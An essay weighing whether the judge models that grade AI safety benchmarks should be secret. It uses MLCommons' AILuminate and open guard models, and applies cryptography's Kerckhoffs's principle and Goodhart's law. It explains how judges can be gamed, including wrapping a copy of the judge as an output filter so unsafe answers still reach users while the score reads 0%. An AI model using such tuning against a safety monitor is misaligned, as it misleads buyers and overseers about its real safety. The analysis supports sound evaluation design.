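# Should the Judge Models That Grade AI Safety Be Kept Secret?

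## What a safety judge is and which parts of it can be secret

A safety judge is an AI model, or a group of them, that automatically decides whether another AI model's output is safe. Judges took over this work from people because a safety test can produce tens of thousands of answers. Human raters usually give the best verdicts, but they are slow and their results are hard to reproduce, as Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) point out in *AILuminate*. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, observes that almost every paper on jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its own safeguards) reports a success rate produced by an automated judge.

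The tested model is the model whose outputs the judge grades. The developer is the organisation that built the tested model and gains from a good grade. The evaluator is the organisation that owns and runs the judge.

An evaluator has to decide how much of its judge to publish. A developer who can see the judge can tune a model until it passes, whether or not the model has become any safer. But if the judge is secret, outsiders have to take its verdicts on trust. Cryptographers and security engineers have argued for well over a century about whether the design of a protective device should be public, and their arguments bear on this choice. A judge has many parts, and the evaluator can decide separately whether to publish each one.

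### What a judge computes

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, write a judge as a function:

R = P_θ(X, C)

X is the material to assess. C is the context, meaning the instructions, criteria and sometimes a few worked examples. θ is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. R is the result, which can be a score, a ranking or a choice between candidates. Safety judging mostly uses the simplest form, in which X is one prompt together with the tested model's output, C is a rubric (the written instructions and criteria), and R is either "safe" or "unsafe".

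The judge needs to see the prompt because the same response can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. "Yes, two kilos should do it" is fine as an answer about flour but not about explosives. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a jailbreak test in which the tested model receives a disguised request and the judge receives the undisguised version along with the model's response.

Such a judge can go wrong in two ways. Its false-safe rate is the share of unsafe outputs that it passes as safe, and its false-unsafe rate is the share of safe outputs that it marks as unsafe. Suppose careful human raters would call 50 of 1,000 outputs unsafe and 950 safe. A judge with a false-safe rate of 20% catches 40 of the 50 unsafe outputs and misses 10. If its false-unsafe rate is 4%, it also flags 38 of the 950 safe outputs. The reported total is then 78 unsafe outputs, or 7.8%, when the true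 rate is 5%, and almost half of the flagged outputs are safe. The 4% rate distorts the score more than the 20% rate does because safe outputs are much more common, as they normally are with models that have had safety training.

### Where judges work, and who might want to look inside

Judges do three jobs. In a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, the evaluator combines the judge's verdicts into a score or grade. In training, the developer converts each verdict into a reward, and the training process adjusts the model to get more reward. In a live product, a judge can block the model's unsafe outputs before the user sees them, and a judge used this way is called a guard model.

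The consequences of an error depend on the job. A false-unsafe verdict lowers a benchmarked model's score by a fraction of a percentage point, but in a product it leaves a user's harmless question unanswered. In training, a systematic false-safe error is worse than an occasional one, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns the reward. The same model can technically do more than one of these jobs, though. Meta designed Llama Guard as a guard model, and MLCommons uses it as the judge in the simplest version of its benchmark.

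A judge can also be kept secret from different parties. The most obvious is the developer, which has both a motive to tailor its model to the judge and the engineers to do it. An honest developer also has a good reason to want details, because it needs to know which outputs failed in order to fix them. An outside attacker cares mainly about guard models and wants to find unsafe outputs that they will miss. The tested model counts separately from its developer, because it may have been trained on a published rubric or may come across grading material while it works. The public includes companies that buy AI products based on a grade. The auditor is an outsider who checks that the judge is accurate and that the evaluator applied it as claimed.

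The developer and the attacker can read whatever the public can read, so an evaluator cannot inform buyers about a judge's internals without also informing the developer. An evaluator can disclose selectively only by showing an auditor something it withholds from the public.

### The parts

The base model is the general-purpose or safety model from which the evaluator built the judge. Readers who know only its name can spot a possible bias, because a judge built on one developer's model might favour that developer's products. This worry led MLCommons to use several models.

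The weights are the judge itself in runnable form. Anyone who has them can run the judge privately as many times as they like and calculate how a small change to an output would shift the verdict. Query access, which only lets someone submit outputs and see the verdicts, provides much less. If the evaluator fine-tuned the base model (trained it further on examples of the task), they can also publish or hide the fine-tuning data. This data contains outputs with human labels, so it shows in fair detail where the evaluator draws the line between safe and unsafe outputs.

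The rubric often has two layers. A policy document, written for people, sets out what counts as unsafe. There may also be a working prompt, which is the text the judge receives, with its own phrasing and examples. An evaluator can publish the policy and keep the prompt secret.

Thresholds decide what happens to doubtful cases. Many judges produce a probability for each verdict, and someone has to choose where "safe" stops. MLCommons bases its thresholds on entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is:

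H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the two verdicts and p is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, a 95-to-5 split gives an entropy of about 0.20 and a 60-to-40 split about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. An evaluator that fears false-safe errors could, for instance, overrule every "safe" verdict with an entropy above 0.5, which would catch those where the model put less than about 80% on "safe". Moving that cut-off trades one kind of error for the other without touching the weights.

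When a judge consists of several models that vote, it also includes a rule for combining their votes, which can greatly change its error rates. Suppose three models each pass 20% of unsafe outputs and flag 10% of safe ones, and assume, optimistically, that their mistakes are independent. If a single "unsafe" vote fails an output, the group passes only 0.8% of unsafe outputs but flags 27% of safe ones. Under majority voting, the figures are about 10% and 3%. Someone who knew all three models but not the rule would not know whether the judge was strict or lenient.

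The evaluator measures the judge's error rates on validation data, a set of human-labelled outputs. If the evaluator publishes the rates but keeps the data secret, readers can see the reported error rates but cannot check them. Finally, the individual verdicts are the judge's decisions on each output of a particular tested model. Most benchmarks publish totals, but a developer who gets the itemised list can see exactly which answers failed, and someone who also gets the answers can dispute the verdicts.

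Keeping the judge secret is separate from keeping the test prompts secret, just as an exam's marking scheme is separate from its questions. A developer who has the prompts can train a model to handle those particular questions, even if the judge is secret. With access to the judge, a developer can train a model to produce answers that the judge will pass on any question, so keeping the prompts secret doesn't protect against this.

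### AILuminate

The best-documented partly secret judge is the one used in AILuminate, a safety benchmark that MLCommons launched in December 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore-based nonprofit. MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, and its members include universities, small firms and most of the large AI developers. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the AILuminate family of benchmarks has been used to test 109 models.

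The safety test covers general-purpose chatbots and single exchanges of one prompt and one response. The prompts fall into twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, privacy, defamation and specialised advice. They imitate two types of user: one who asks directly for something harmful, and one who knows a little about safeguards and offers an excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The test does not cover expert attackers.

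MLCommons bought the prompts from three suppliers and divided them at random into two sets of 12,000. The practice set is available to developers, and a tenth of it is public. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential so that developers cannot fit their models to it, and has reserve prompts to rotate in.

The rubric is public and quite specific. In the categories for violent, nonviolent and sex-related crimes, a response may describe a crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. Raters should lean towards benign when a response is truly ambiguous. Medical, legal, financial and electoral advice passes if the response includes a disclaimer anywhere, and raters are told not to assess whether the advice is correct. Developers can learn a lot from this document, and so can buyers, who might otherwise assume that a good grade for specialised advice reflects its accuracy.

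The judge that applies the rubric is an ensemble. Some members are open safety models that MLCommons fine-tuned, and others are general-purpose models working from a prompt. The fine-tuning data came from several AI systems' responses to practice prompts. Two contractors supplied human labels from three raters per response, and the majority decided the label. Ghosh and colleagues describe these steps and name the models they considered as starting points, but they do not disclose which models they chose, the fine-tuning data or the rule for combining the members' verdicts. They withhold these details because a developer could otherwise install the ensemble in its own product as a guard model and get a perfect score for a system that is less than perfectly safe. They say only that the combining rule is meant to minimize false-safe verdicts and give results that are repeatable across runs.

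insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that, at launch, none of the tested models had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the judge. Maintaining this secrecy is a little tricky because the working group behind the benchmark includes people from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and several of the paper's main authors work for developers. MLCommons says in its FAQ that it doesn't share the judge's training data with anyone, including members. It responds to concerns about conflicts of interest by citing the open design process, the outside prompt suppliers and its belief that there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. It is still unclear from these answers which individuals know what is in the ensemble.

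Developers can get at the benchmark in four forms, and MLCommons' *Technical Users* sets out the terms:

- The demo test uses 1,200 openly licensed prompts, with an open judge such as Llama Guard. Anyone can run it offline.
- The offline practice test has the 12,000 practice prompts, again with an open judge.
- The online practice test also has 12,000 prompts, but the private judge grades them. The developer may use the results internally but may not publish them under the MLCommons name.
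- The official test combines the confidential prompts with the private judge. Only these results are publishable.

(The same page describes the demo prompts as a sample of the official test. The paper and the question-and-answer page both place them in the practice set, which must be right, or a tenth of the confidential prompts would be on the open web.)

The information developers receive also depends on the test. After an official test, a developer receives a grade report but no list of failed items. In the demo and practice tests, MLCommons lets developers see how the judge classified individual prompts. The online practice test uses the private judge, which gives developers a form of query access. They cannot inspect the judge, but they can see how it classifies thousands of outputs. MLCommons expects the offline version, which uses an open judge, to have about the same statistical performance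 as the official test in most circumstances. If so, the private judge adds little accuracy when developers are not trying to game the test, and the reason to keep it private is that some might try.

The public sees a grade, which MLCommons calculates by dividing the percentage of a model's responses that the judge marked unsafe by the percentage for a reference system. For the reference, it takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. A model with at most half the reference's rate of unsafe responses is graded Very Good. Up to one and a half times the reference rate is Good, up to three times is Fair, and anything higher is Poor. Excellent requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference rate. On MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page, for example, Claude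 3.5 Sonnet and the small open model Gemma 2 9b are both graded Very Good, and GPT-4o is graded Good.

Ghosh and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty in these grades: the choice of prompts, the randomness in a model's responses, and errors by the judge. They report that judge error was the largest they had observed. The error band around a result can span more than one grade. They tuned the ensemble to keep false-safe verdicts low and accepted a high false-unsafe rate in return, so reported scores probably make models look worse than they are. Their discussion of the problem gives no figure for either rate.

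They argue that the relative grades largely correct for the bias, since it affects the reference system too. This is only partly convincing. If the reference system has a true unsafe rate of 5%, the earlier judge, with its 20% false-safe rate and 4% false-unsafe rate, would report 7.8%. A model with half that true rate, 2.5%, would score 5.9%. The true ratio of 0.5 is enough for a grade of Very Good, but the measured ratio is 0.76, which is only Good. False alarms add roughly the same amount to both scores, which pulls every ratio towards one and penalizes the safest models most.

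The top grade, Excellent, has no such correction. It allows 12 unsafe verdicts in 12,000, but a judge that wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as unsafe would give a flawless model about 120. A model that refused every prompt might still earn the grade, since a flat refusal is hard to misjudge and the benchmark does not measure usefulness. No model had earned an Excellent in version 1.0.

### What has changed since version 1.0

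The safety test has not changed very much. MLCommons (2025) released version 1.1, which added French, during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Chinese followed. As of June 2026, its overview page still described a tuned ensemble, 12,000 private prompts per language and the same five grades.

The bigger change is a second judge, used in the draft jailbreak benchmark (version 0.5) that MLCommons published in October 2025. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) explains why the old ensemble was unsuitable. MLCommons had tuned it for a setting in which most responses are safe, which may not be true under attack, and some of its members could not accept prompts as long as the attacks. The replacement is one general model with a carefully written prompt. The paper also calls it an improved subset of the version 1.0 judge, which would make sense if the model was already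 in the ensemble.

What is kept secret also differs here. The underlying prompts are the public demo set, but the attacks that disguise them and the identity of the judge model are secret. The judge's error rates, 17.1% false-safe and 29.7% false-unsafe, are public. The team measured them on a set of 921 human-checked items that it put through every attack technique. It also published the rates for four unnamed candidates it rejected. One had a lower false-safe rate, 11.4%, but flagged 76% of safe outputs. Another flagged only 1.3% of safe outputs but let through 85% of the unsafe ones.

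MLCommons says that error rates like these are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. Because the rates are public, readers can estimate roughly how they affect the results. The 39 text models in the draft averaged 39.9% unsafe responses under attack. If the published rates held for those responses, the true figure would be about 19%, with false alarms making up the rest. The same calculation fails for ordinary prompts without attacks, where the average was 20.1% unsafe, because a judge with a 29.7% false-unsafe rate would always report at least 29.7%. So the judge must be more accurate on ordinary responses than on responses to attacks, and a single pair of error rates does not describe it. The error rates also differed in a variant for prompts with images, which used the same model with a different working prompt and a much narrower task. Its false-safe rate was 5.5% and its false-unsafe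 rate was 9.0%.

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in early 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) instead introduced a new method that starts from a taxonomy of attacks, and in June its overview still listed the benchmark as a version 0.5 draft.

### Judges with public weights

Many judges are far more open than this. The classifier from HarmBench, a 2024 test suite for jailbreaks, is built on Meta's Llama 2 13B, and anyone can download it. Meta released its own judge, Llama Guard, in December 2023 and a fourth version in April 2025. The Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard (2024) on Mistral 7B and released the training examples along with the weights. Google's ShieldGemma (2024) gives a probability instead of a verdict, so whoever runs it picks the threshold. Two more judges followed in autumn 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial",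 between safe and unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no fixed rubric and applies a policy that the user writes and supplies with each request.

| Part | AILuminate safety judge | AILuminate jailbreak judge (v0.5) | Judges with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Secret, though the candidates are public | Secret | Public |
| Weights | Secret | Secret | Public |
| Rubric | Public policy, secret working prompts | Public policy, secret working prompt | Public, or written by the user |
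| Thresholds | Method public, values secret | None described | Open to inspection, often the user's choice |
| Combining rule | Secret | None (one model) | None (one model) |
| Fine-tuning data | Secret | None described | Public for WildGuard, secret for Llama Guard |
| Validation data | Described, not published | Described, not published | Public for WildGuard |
| Error rates | Described in words | Public | Public, and anyone with labelled outputs can measure them |
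| Individual verdicts | Developer only, practice tests only | Not published | Available to anyone who runs the judge |

A judge with public weights can still have secret parts. Llama Guard's users can run the model but cannot see the examples it was trained on. The AILuminate ensemble, in turn, may be less secret than it looks in the table. Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma were among the starting points that Ghosh and colleagues considered, so some of what MLCommons keeps confidential may be a modified copy of a model that anyone can download.

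## Kerckhoffs's principle and whether a judge has a key

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, an article on military ciphers. The second of his six requirements for a good cipher system is that the system should not depend on secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands" (translation reprinted in Gantmann and Akhawe, *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*). This is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system".

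The enemy must not know the key, a small piece of information that the sender and recipient share. In a very simple cipher, the system might be "move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet" and the key would be the number of places. That cipher is useless because there are only 25 keys to try. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tested a trillion of them every second would take about five billion billion years, on average, to find the right one.

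Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that the correspondents be able to change the key whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget this. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) takes the two requirements together to mean that any security system should have few secrets and that these should be easy to replace, because every secret is a place where the system can break.

### Why cryptographers publish everything except the key

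One reason is that designs leak. Engineers change jobs, and anyone who gets hold of a device can take it apart. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who heard from a former official that the US National Security Agency's computer security centre assumed the Kremlin would get serial number 1 of any new device.

A key is also a better thing to keep secret than an algorithm. Schneier writes in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that algorithms "make terrible secrets", and Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons to prefer keys. First, it is easy to use different keys in different places and at different times, which limits the damage from a stolen key, whereas few organisations can keep changing their algorithms. Second, if a computer picks the key at random, the designer can calculate how much work it would take to guess it, which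 nobody can do for a secret algorithm.

The last reason is that public scrutiny finds flaws. *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) warns that when people cannot discuss weaknesses openly, attackers may know about a problem long before most defenders do.

The MIFARE Classic card illustrates all three. Philips released this contactless card in 1994, and it became the basis of London's Oyster card, the Dutch national travel card and many office door passes. Philips kept the card's cipher secret. In late 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz showed that they had worked out much of it by grinding down chips and photographing the circuits under a microscope. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen published the full design in 2008, after a Dutch court refused to stop them. The cipher was weak. Its keys had only 48 bits, so a machine testing a billion a second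 could try them all in a little over three days. Flaws in the cipher also let the Nijmegen group recover a key from a card reader in under a second, without trying every key.

The secrecy had some value, since it held for about 13 years. But it also kept the cipher from people who could have told Philips in 1994 that it was weak. Once the secrecy failed, changing the keys didn't help, and operators had to move to different cards.

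The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held an open competition when it needed a new standard cipher. In 1997 it invited anyone to submit a design, on condition that they made it public. Fifteen designs entered the first round, and cryptographers, including the rival entrants, tried to break them. They found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry at the same conference where the company presented it. The institute chose a Belgian design in 2000 and made it the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year. Attackers have been able to read the design ever since, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

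Two cases don't prove a rule, and these are a somewhat biased sample, because a secret cipher that nobody breaks doesn't make the news. Governments still keep secret many of the ciphers that protect classified material.

### Relying on secrecy and adding it on top

Hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) defends transparency but accepts that if engineers build in the best protections they know and keep the design secret, an attacker has to work out the design first. It objects to relying on obscurity as the main protection, which it calls risky at best and a source of false confidence at worst. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, similarly says that obscurity "actually works in many cases" but that vendors should not depend on it as their primary protection.

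Bellovin also saw nothing wrong with secrecy as an extra hurdle. His example was the German Enigma machine, which held up British codebreakers because they did not know how the keyboard connected to the rotors. The Germans had used plain alphabetical order, which the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski eventually guessed. A good practical rule from Petitcolas is that the method need not be public, but its designers should treat it as public while creating it.

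An evaluator can find out which kind of secrecy it has by imagining that its judge leaks. If developers could still raise their grades only by making their models safer, the secrecy was an extra layer of protection. AILuminate's designers withhold their ensemble because a developer could use it to get an undeserved perfect score, so by their own account it fails this test.

Machine-learning researchers had a similar experience with defences against inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that seven of nine recent defences worked mainly by denying attackers useful information about which small changes would shift the model's output. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Researchers now expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it against an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

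### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Publishing a design helps both friendly experts and attackers find its flaws. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under standard assumptions these two effects cancel out. He developed the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

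He starts from models of how software becomes more reliable with testing. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, and the ones that remain are harder and harder to find. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance of a failure in the next hour is roughly

E ≈ K / t

where K depends on how good the software was at the start. Suppose that hiding the design makes flaws λ times harder to find. If this slows only the attacker, the chance that the attacker finds a flaw in the next hour falls to K/λt. But if the testers also had to work without the design, their t hours were worth only t/λ, and the λs cancel:

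E ≈ K / (λ × t/λ) = K / t

Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ is 5, testing lasts 10,000 hours, and K is set to 1 for simplicity, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find the next flaw in an open design. With a closed design, the testers have done the equivalent of only 2,000 hours, so an attacker who had the design would find the next flaw in about 2,000 hours. An attacker without the design takes five times as long, which is again 10,000 hours.

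The result holds if there are many flaws, they are independent and identically distributed, people find them at random, and someone fixes each one as soon as it turns up. Anderson did not think real systems meet all these conditions. He valued the theorem because it directs attention to the ways they don't.

One of his examples is the security processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Their design stayed relatively obscure for about 20 years, and few outsiders paid them attention. After the first attacks appeared in late 2000, researchers soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The flaws were related, so finding one helped researchers find others.

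He also describes a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one, and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker uses.

Judges fit the assumptions poorly. A judge's flaws are the kinds of unsafe output that it passes, and there are probably a great many of them because the same thing can be written in so many ways. The flaws are also unlikely to be independent. For example, if a judge were too lenient on answers that open with a warning, that weakness would affect thousands of outputs. A developer that tunes a model against the judge isn't searching for flaws at random either. And a benchmark's evaluator can't repair each flaw immediately, because scores from a changed judge are hard to compare with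 the old ones.

The argument also assumes that secrecy slows attackers and defenders by the same factor, which is probably not true of AILuminate. MLCommons can test its own ensemble with full access, so λ is 1 for its staff. Developers can learn from the verdicts in the online practice test. Most independent researchers who might publish a flaw have only the grades, so their λ is enormous. The secrecy therefore slows outside critics more than it slows the companies it is aimed at. MLCommons' staff and contractors could make up for the missing critics if they looked hard enough, but Anderson observes that testers paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack the product after its release.

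### Swire's conditions

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) asks why programmers say there is no security through obscurity while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. He answers with the example of a pit covered with leaves, which works very well against the first intruder but badly against the tenth, who has heard about it and walks around it.

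Secrecy is therefore most useful when attacks are rare, and when attackers learn little from each one and can't pass on what they learn. Swire weighs this against the benefits of disclosure over time. If outsiders can find flaws and the owner can repair them, openness makes the system stronger, and it also makes the owner more accountable. He thought openness was better for most computer security, because anyone can attack a firewall or a popular program repeatedly with almost no effort.

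Swire allowed for two ways in which secrecy can survive repeated attacks. First, a defender can keep changing what is hidden, for example by moving a concealed pit or changing a key, so that each attack is like the first one. Second, attackers may learn nothing about the defence from their attempts. Someone who walks past a hidden camera doesn't learn that it exists or where it points, so Swire thought there was good reason to keep surveillance systems secret.

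The 2004 version of his model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes, compares how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Disclosure helps defenders more when many third parties depend on the system and the owner cannot inform only the friendly ones.

Security professionals objected to parts of Swire's argument. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, argued that it is harder than Swire admits to estimate how much attackers learn, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that making this estimate is often hard. Aitel (2004), writing on the Full Disclosure mailing list, objected that Swire had confused looking for flaws in a program with attacking someone else's live system. Researchers usually look for flaws in a copy of the program on their own machine, which they can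 reset as often as they like.

Aitel's distinction matters a great deal for judges. If the weights are public, a developer can try as many outputs as it likes in private, and there is no point in asking how often it attacks. Swire's conditions are informative only if the developer or attacker has to go through the evaluator, and then the answers depend on what the judge is for:

| Use of a secret judge | How often someone can try to fool it | What they learn each time | Who else finds out | How quickly the evaluator can repair it |
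|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official benchmark test | Perhaps a few times per model | A grade | Probably nobody, since developers compete | Slowly, because grades have to stay comparable |
| Practice test with the private judge | Thousands of outputs in one run | The verdict on each output | Probably nobody | Slowly, for the same reason |
| Guard model in a product | All day, by anyone | Usually, whether the product blocked the output | Everyone, once somebody posts a trick that works | Quickly, since there are no old grades to protect |

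The official test is most like Swire's hidden camera, and his conditions favour secrecy most there. A guard model is more like a firewall. Its owner can't expect to hide its weak spots for long, but can patch them without having to keep scores comparable with last year's. The practice test lets developers probe the same judge that MLCommons wants to keep secret for the official test. Shostack's warning applies here because, if developers learn more from the practice verdicts than MLCommons expects, secrecy protects the official test less than it thinks.

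Swire's point about third parties, however, favors disclosure. Buyers and regulators rely on a benchmark's grades, and an evaluator cannot practically brief them all in confidence. He also warned that a system's owner may ignore benefits to others when deciding what to publish. An evaluator that keeps its judge secret avoids some embarrassment, but much of the harm from undetected errors falls on buyers.

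### What could serve as a judge's key

If an evaluator needed to keep only a key secret, it could publish the rest of the judge, which would resolve much of the dilemma. The key would have to be unpredictable and easy to replace, and replacing it after a leak would have to fully restore the protection.

With a good cipher, a key that is wrong by a single bit produces gibberish, so an attacker gains nothing from being close. But a developer who wants outputs to pass a judge doesn't need to know its secret exactly, because an output that fools one version of the judge may well fool the next. So it isn't enough for a judge's key to be hard to guess; its verdicts also have to be unpredictable to someone who knows everything except the key.

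In Kerckhoffs's terms, a judge's weights are closer to the machine than to the key. A judge with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 128 billion bits, a billion times as many as a 128-bit key, but those bits aren't picked at random. They come from training, often starting from a public model, and the evaluator wants the judge to agree with human raters who follow a written policy. A developer could train its own judge on similar material and predict many of the verdicts. Replacing the weights is also expensive, because it requires a new round of validation and may require new training data. After a leak, anyone with a copy can keep it forever, and a replacement that the evaluator trained in the same way may have the same blind spots.

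**Rubric wording.** A hidden working prompt is much easier to replace. Somebody can write a new one in an afternoon, although the evaluator should then measure the error rates again. There are endless possible wordings, so nobody will guess the exact text, but all of them are supposed to express the same policy. A wording therefore works as a key only to the extent that verdicts depend arbitrarily on phrasing. If two wordings give the same verdict on 97% of outputs, a developer that has tuned its model to the leaked one may keep most of its advantage after the switch. If they agree on only 80%, the switch protects the judge better, but one verdict in five depends on the phrasing, and a developer with a bad grade has a legitimate complaint.

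A random choice from a pool of judges can serve as a key. The choice is truly random and easy to redo, but the key is very small. Choosing one judge from a pool of eight gives a key of three bits, and a developer that has tuned its model to one of those judges will face that judge in one test out of eight on average.

The evaluator could draw a new judge for every output, which gives 36,000 bits of randomness over 12,000 outputs, but the developer doesn't need to guess the sequence. An unsafe output that fools six of the eight judges passes 75% of the time, so about 750 of 1,000 such outputs will pass, give or take 30, whatever the draw. The pool does make gaming harder, because the developer has to fool most of the judges instead of one, but that protection comes from the differences between the judges. One leaked judge does limited damage, but if they all leak, drawing again doesn't help,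 and the evaluator has to build new judges, which costs as much as replacing weights.

**Hidden prompts** come closest to a key, although they belong to the test and not to the judge. A developer that has studied AILuminate's practice set can predict the kinds of questions that will come up, but not the exact questions. Swapping in reserve prompts removes the benefit of having memorized the old ones, but people have to write the reserve prompts and the reference system has to answer them too.

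Prompts are also exposed whenever an evaluator tests a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send the developer every prompt and trust it not to keep them. A cryptographic key, by contrast, should not be revealed to the opponent each time it is used. And keeping the prompts secret does nothing to stop a developer from gaming the judge itself.

None of the four is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. The nearest thing is a random draw that the evaluator makes after the developer hands over its model. The draw could decide which prompts and judges to use and which outputs human raters recheck. It takes almost no resources, and the developer can't predict the result or steal it beforehand. But the draw protects only against a developer that prepares for one particular outcome, and a developer can still prepare for all of them.

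Princeton CITP offers a better comparison in its reply to Swire. A navy that has to get a troopship across an ocean can't encrypt the ship, so it has to keep the route secret. Cryptographers have more options, so they can be more selective about what they keep secret. An evaluator is mostly in the navy's position, because its largest secret is how the judge behaves, and it can't freely change that as it can its few small secrets.

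### How far the case for transparency carries over to AI

Hall and colleagues make the fullest attempt to apply the security field's experience to AI. They treat transparency as a way of thinking about what to disclose, to whom, and with what consequences, and don't ask for the release of every detail. They draw three lessons from security.

They want builders to state what a system does not protect against as precisely as what it does. Security engineers do this with a threat model, a description of the attackers and conditions that a design is meant to withstand. Ideally, anyone who thinks of a new threat could read the threat model and see at once whether the design covers it. An evaluator could publish a threat model for a judge without releasing the judge's weights. The evaluator could state, for example, that the judge's error rates hold for ordinary chatbot answers but not for answers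 that a developer has optimized against it.

They also argue that outside scrutiny corrects errors, provided that researchers can report flaws without legal trouble and owners know how to respond. Their case study is anonymised data. Organisations used to remove the names from sensitive datasets and publish the rest, until researchers identified people in data released by AOL and Netflix, which made organisations take the risk seriously. The researchers could demonstrate the problem because they had the data. It would be much harder for outsiders to demonstrate flaws in a judge that they can't run.

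Their last lesson answers the objection that ordinary people would not understand the disclosures. Few people who type a card number into a website have read an encryption standard, but they benefit because experts have read them and the experts' findings shape the products everyone uses. Likewise, a buyer doesn't need to read a judge's weights, as long as someone competent and independent can.

Hall and colleagues then describe how AI differs from security, where there is usually a clear line between a system's design and the private data inside it. A model's training data largely determines how it behaves, so publishing the design alone explains little, while publishing the data can create legal and ethical problems. This applies to judges, whose fine-tuning data may include dangerous answers.

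The most important difference here concerns metrics. Developers optimize AI systems to score well on measures that stand in for what they really want, and publishing a measure can make it easier to game, as Goodhart's law predicts. Yet Hall and colleagues also think that an analysis of a system without its metrics is likely to be seriously incomplete. They concede that the problem of disclosure itself making a system less useful "does not have a good analogue in security", and they leave it open. A safety judge is this kind of metric, so the strongest general argument for transparency in AI admittedly leaves unresolved whether judges should be public.

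The concession may go slightly too far. Spam filters, antivirus programs and banks' fraud checks lose some of their value when the people they are meant to catch can read the rules. Their owners keep at least some of the rules secret and change them constantly, and few security engineers object. But these owners soon hear about many of the errors their systems make, because users complain about spam and customers notice missing money. When a benchmark's judge passes an unsafe answer, nobody complains, and the evaluator may never find out unless someone checks the verdict by hand.

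## Why a published judge can be gamed

The case for keeping a judge secret rests on a short argument:

1. A developer gains from a good grade.
2. If the judge is public, the developer can run it privately and adjust its model until the verdicts improve.
3. Past some point, the score improves faster than the model's safety does.
4. So publishing the judge makes its grades less accurate.

This is an application of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books. The number of books then rises without anyone learning more, and the school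 loses a useful predictor.

Goodhart's law doesn't predict how much accuracy a published judge would lose, or how quickly, and each step of the argument can be disputed.

### What a developer gains from a grade

A high place on a leaderboard brings attention and investment, and a poor safety grade may bring a penalty, as Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* But a developer also suffers if its model hurts someone, and it can be sued even if the model got a good grade.

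MLCommons can also punish gaming. Under the rules Ghosh and colleagues set out, it may exclude developers who use techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety. For example, a developer must not study the topics in the hazard categories and tune its model to refuse questions about them. The system a developer advertises must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban.

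These rules only deter developers who expect MLCommons to catch them. MLCommons relies on technical checks and periodic declarations from developers, and a model that has learned to exploit the judge can't be distinguished from a safe one by its scores. Developers can also game the judge without meaning to. An engineer who tries ten versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best is optimising against the judge, but may believe this is safety work.

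### The filter problem

The easiest way for a developer to exploit a public judge is to install a copy in its product as a guard model, which requires no training. MLCommons gives this as its reason for keeping its ensemble confidential.

Suppose a model gives 500 unsafe answers to 10,000 prompts, and the judge misses 20% of unsafe answers. The developer runs every answer through its copy of the judge and replaces each answer the judge flags with a refusal. In the official test, the judge receives only refusals and answers it has already passed. If its verdicts are consistent, it flags nothing, and the model scores 0% unsafe. The 100 unsafe answers the judge missed still reach users. They make up 1% of all answers, ten times the 0.1% limit for AILuminate's top grade.

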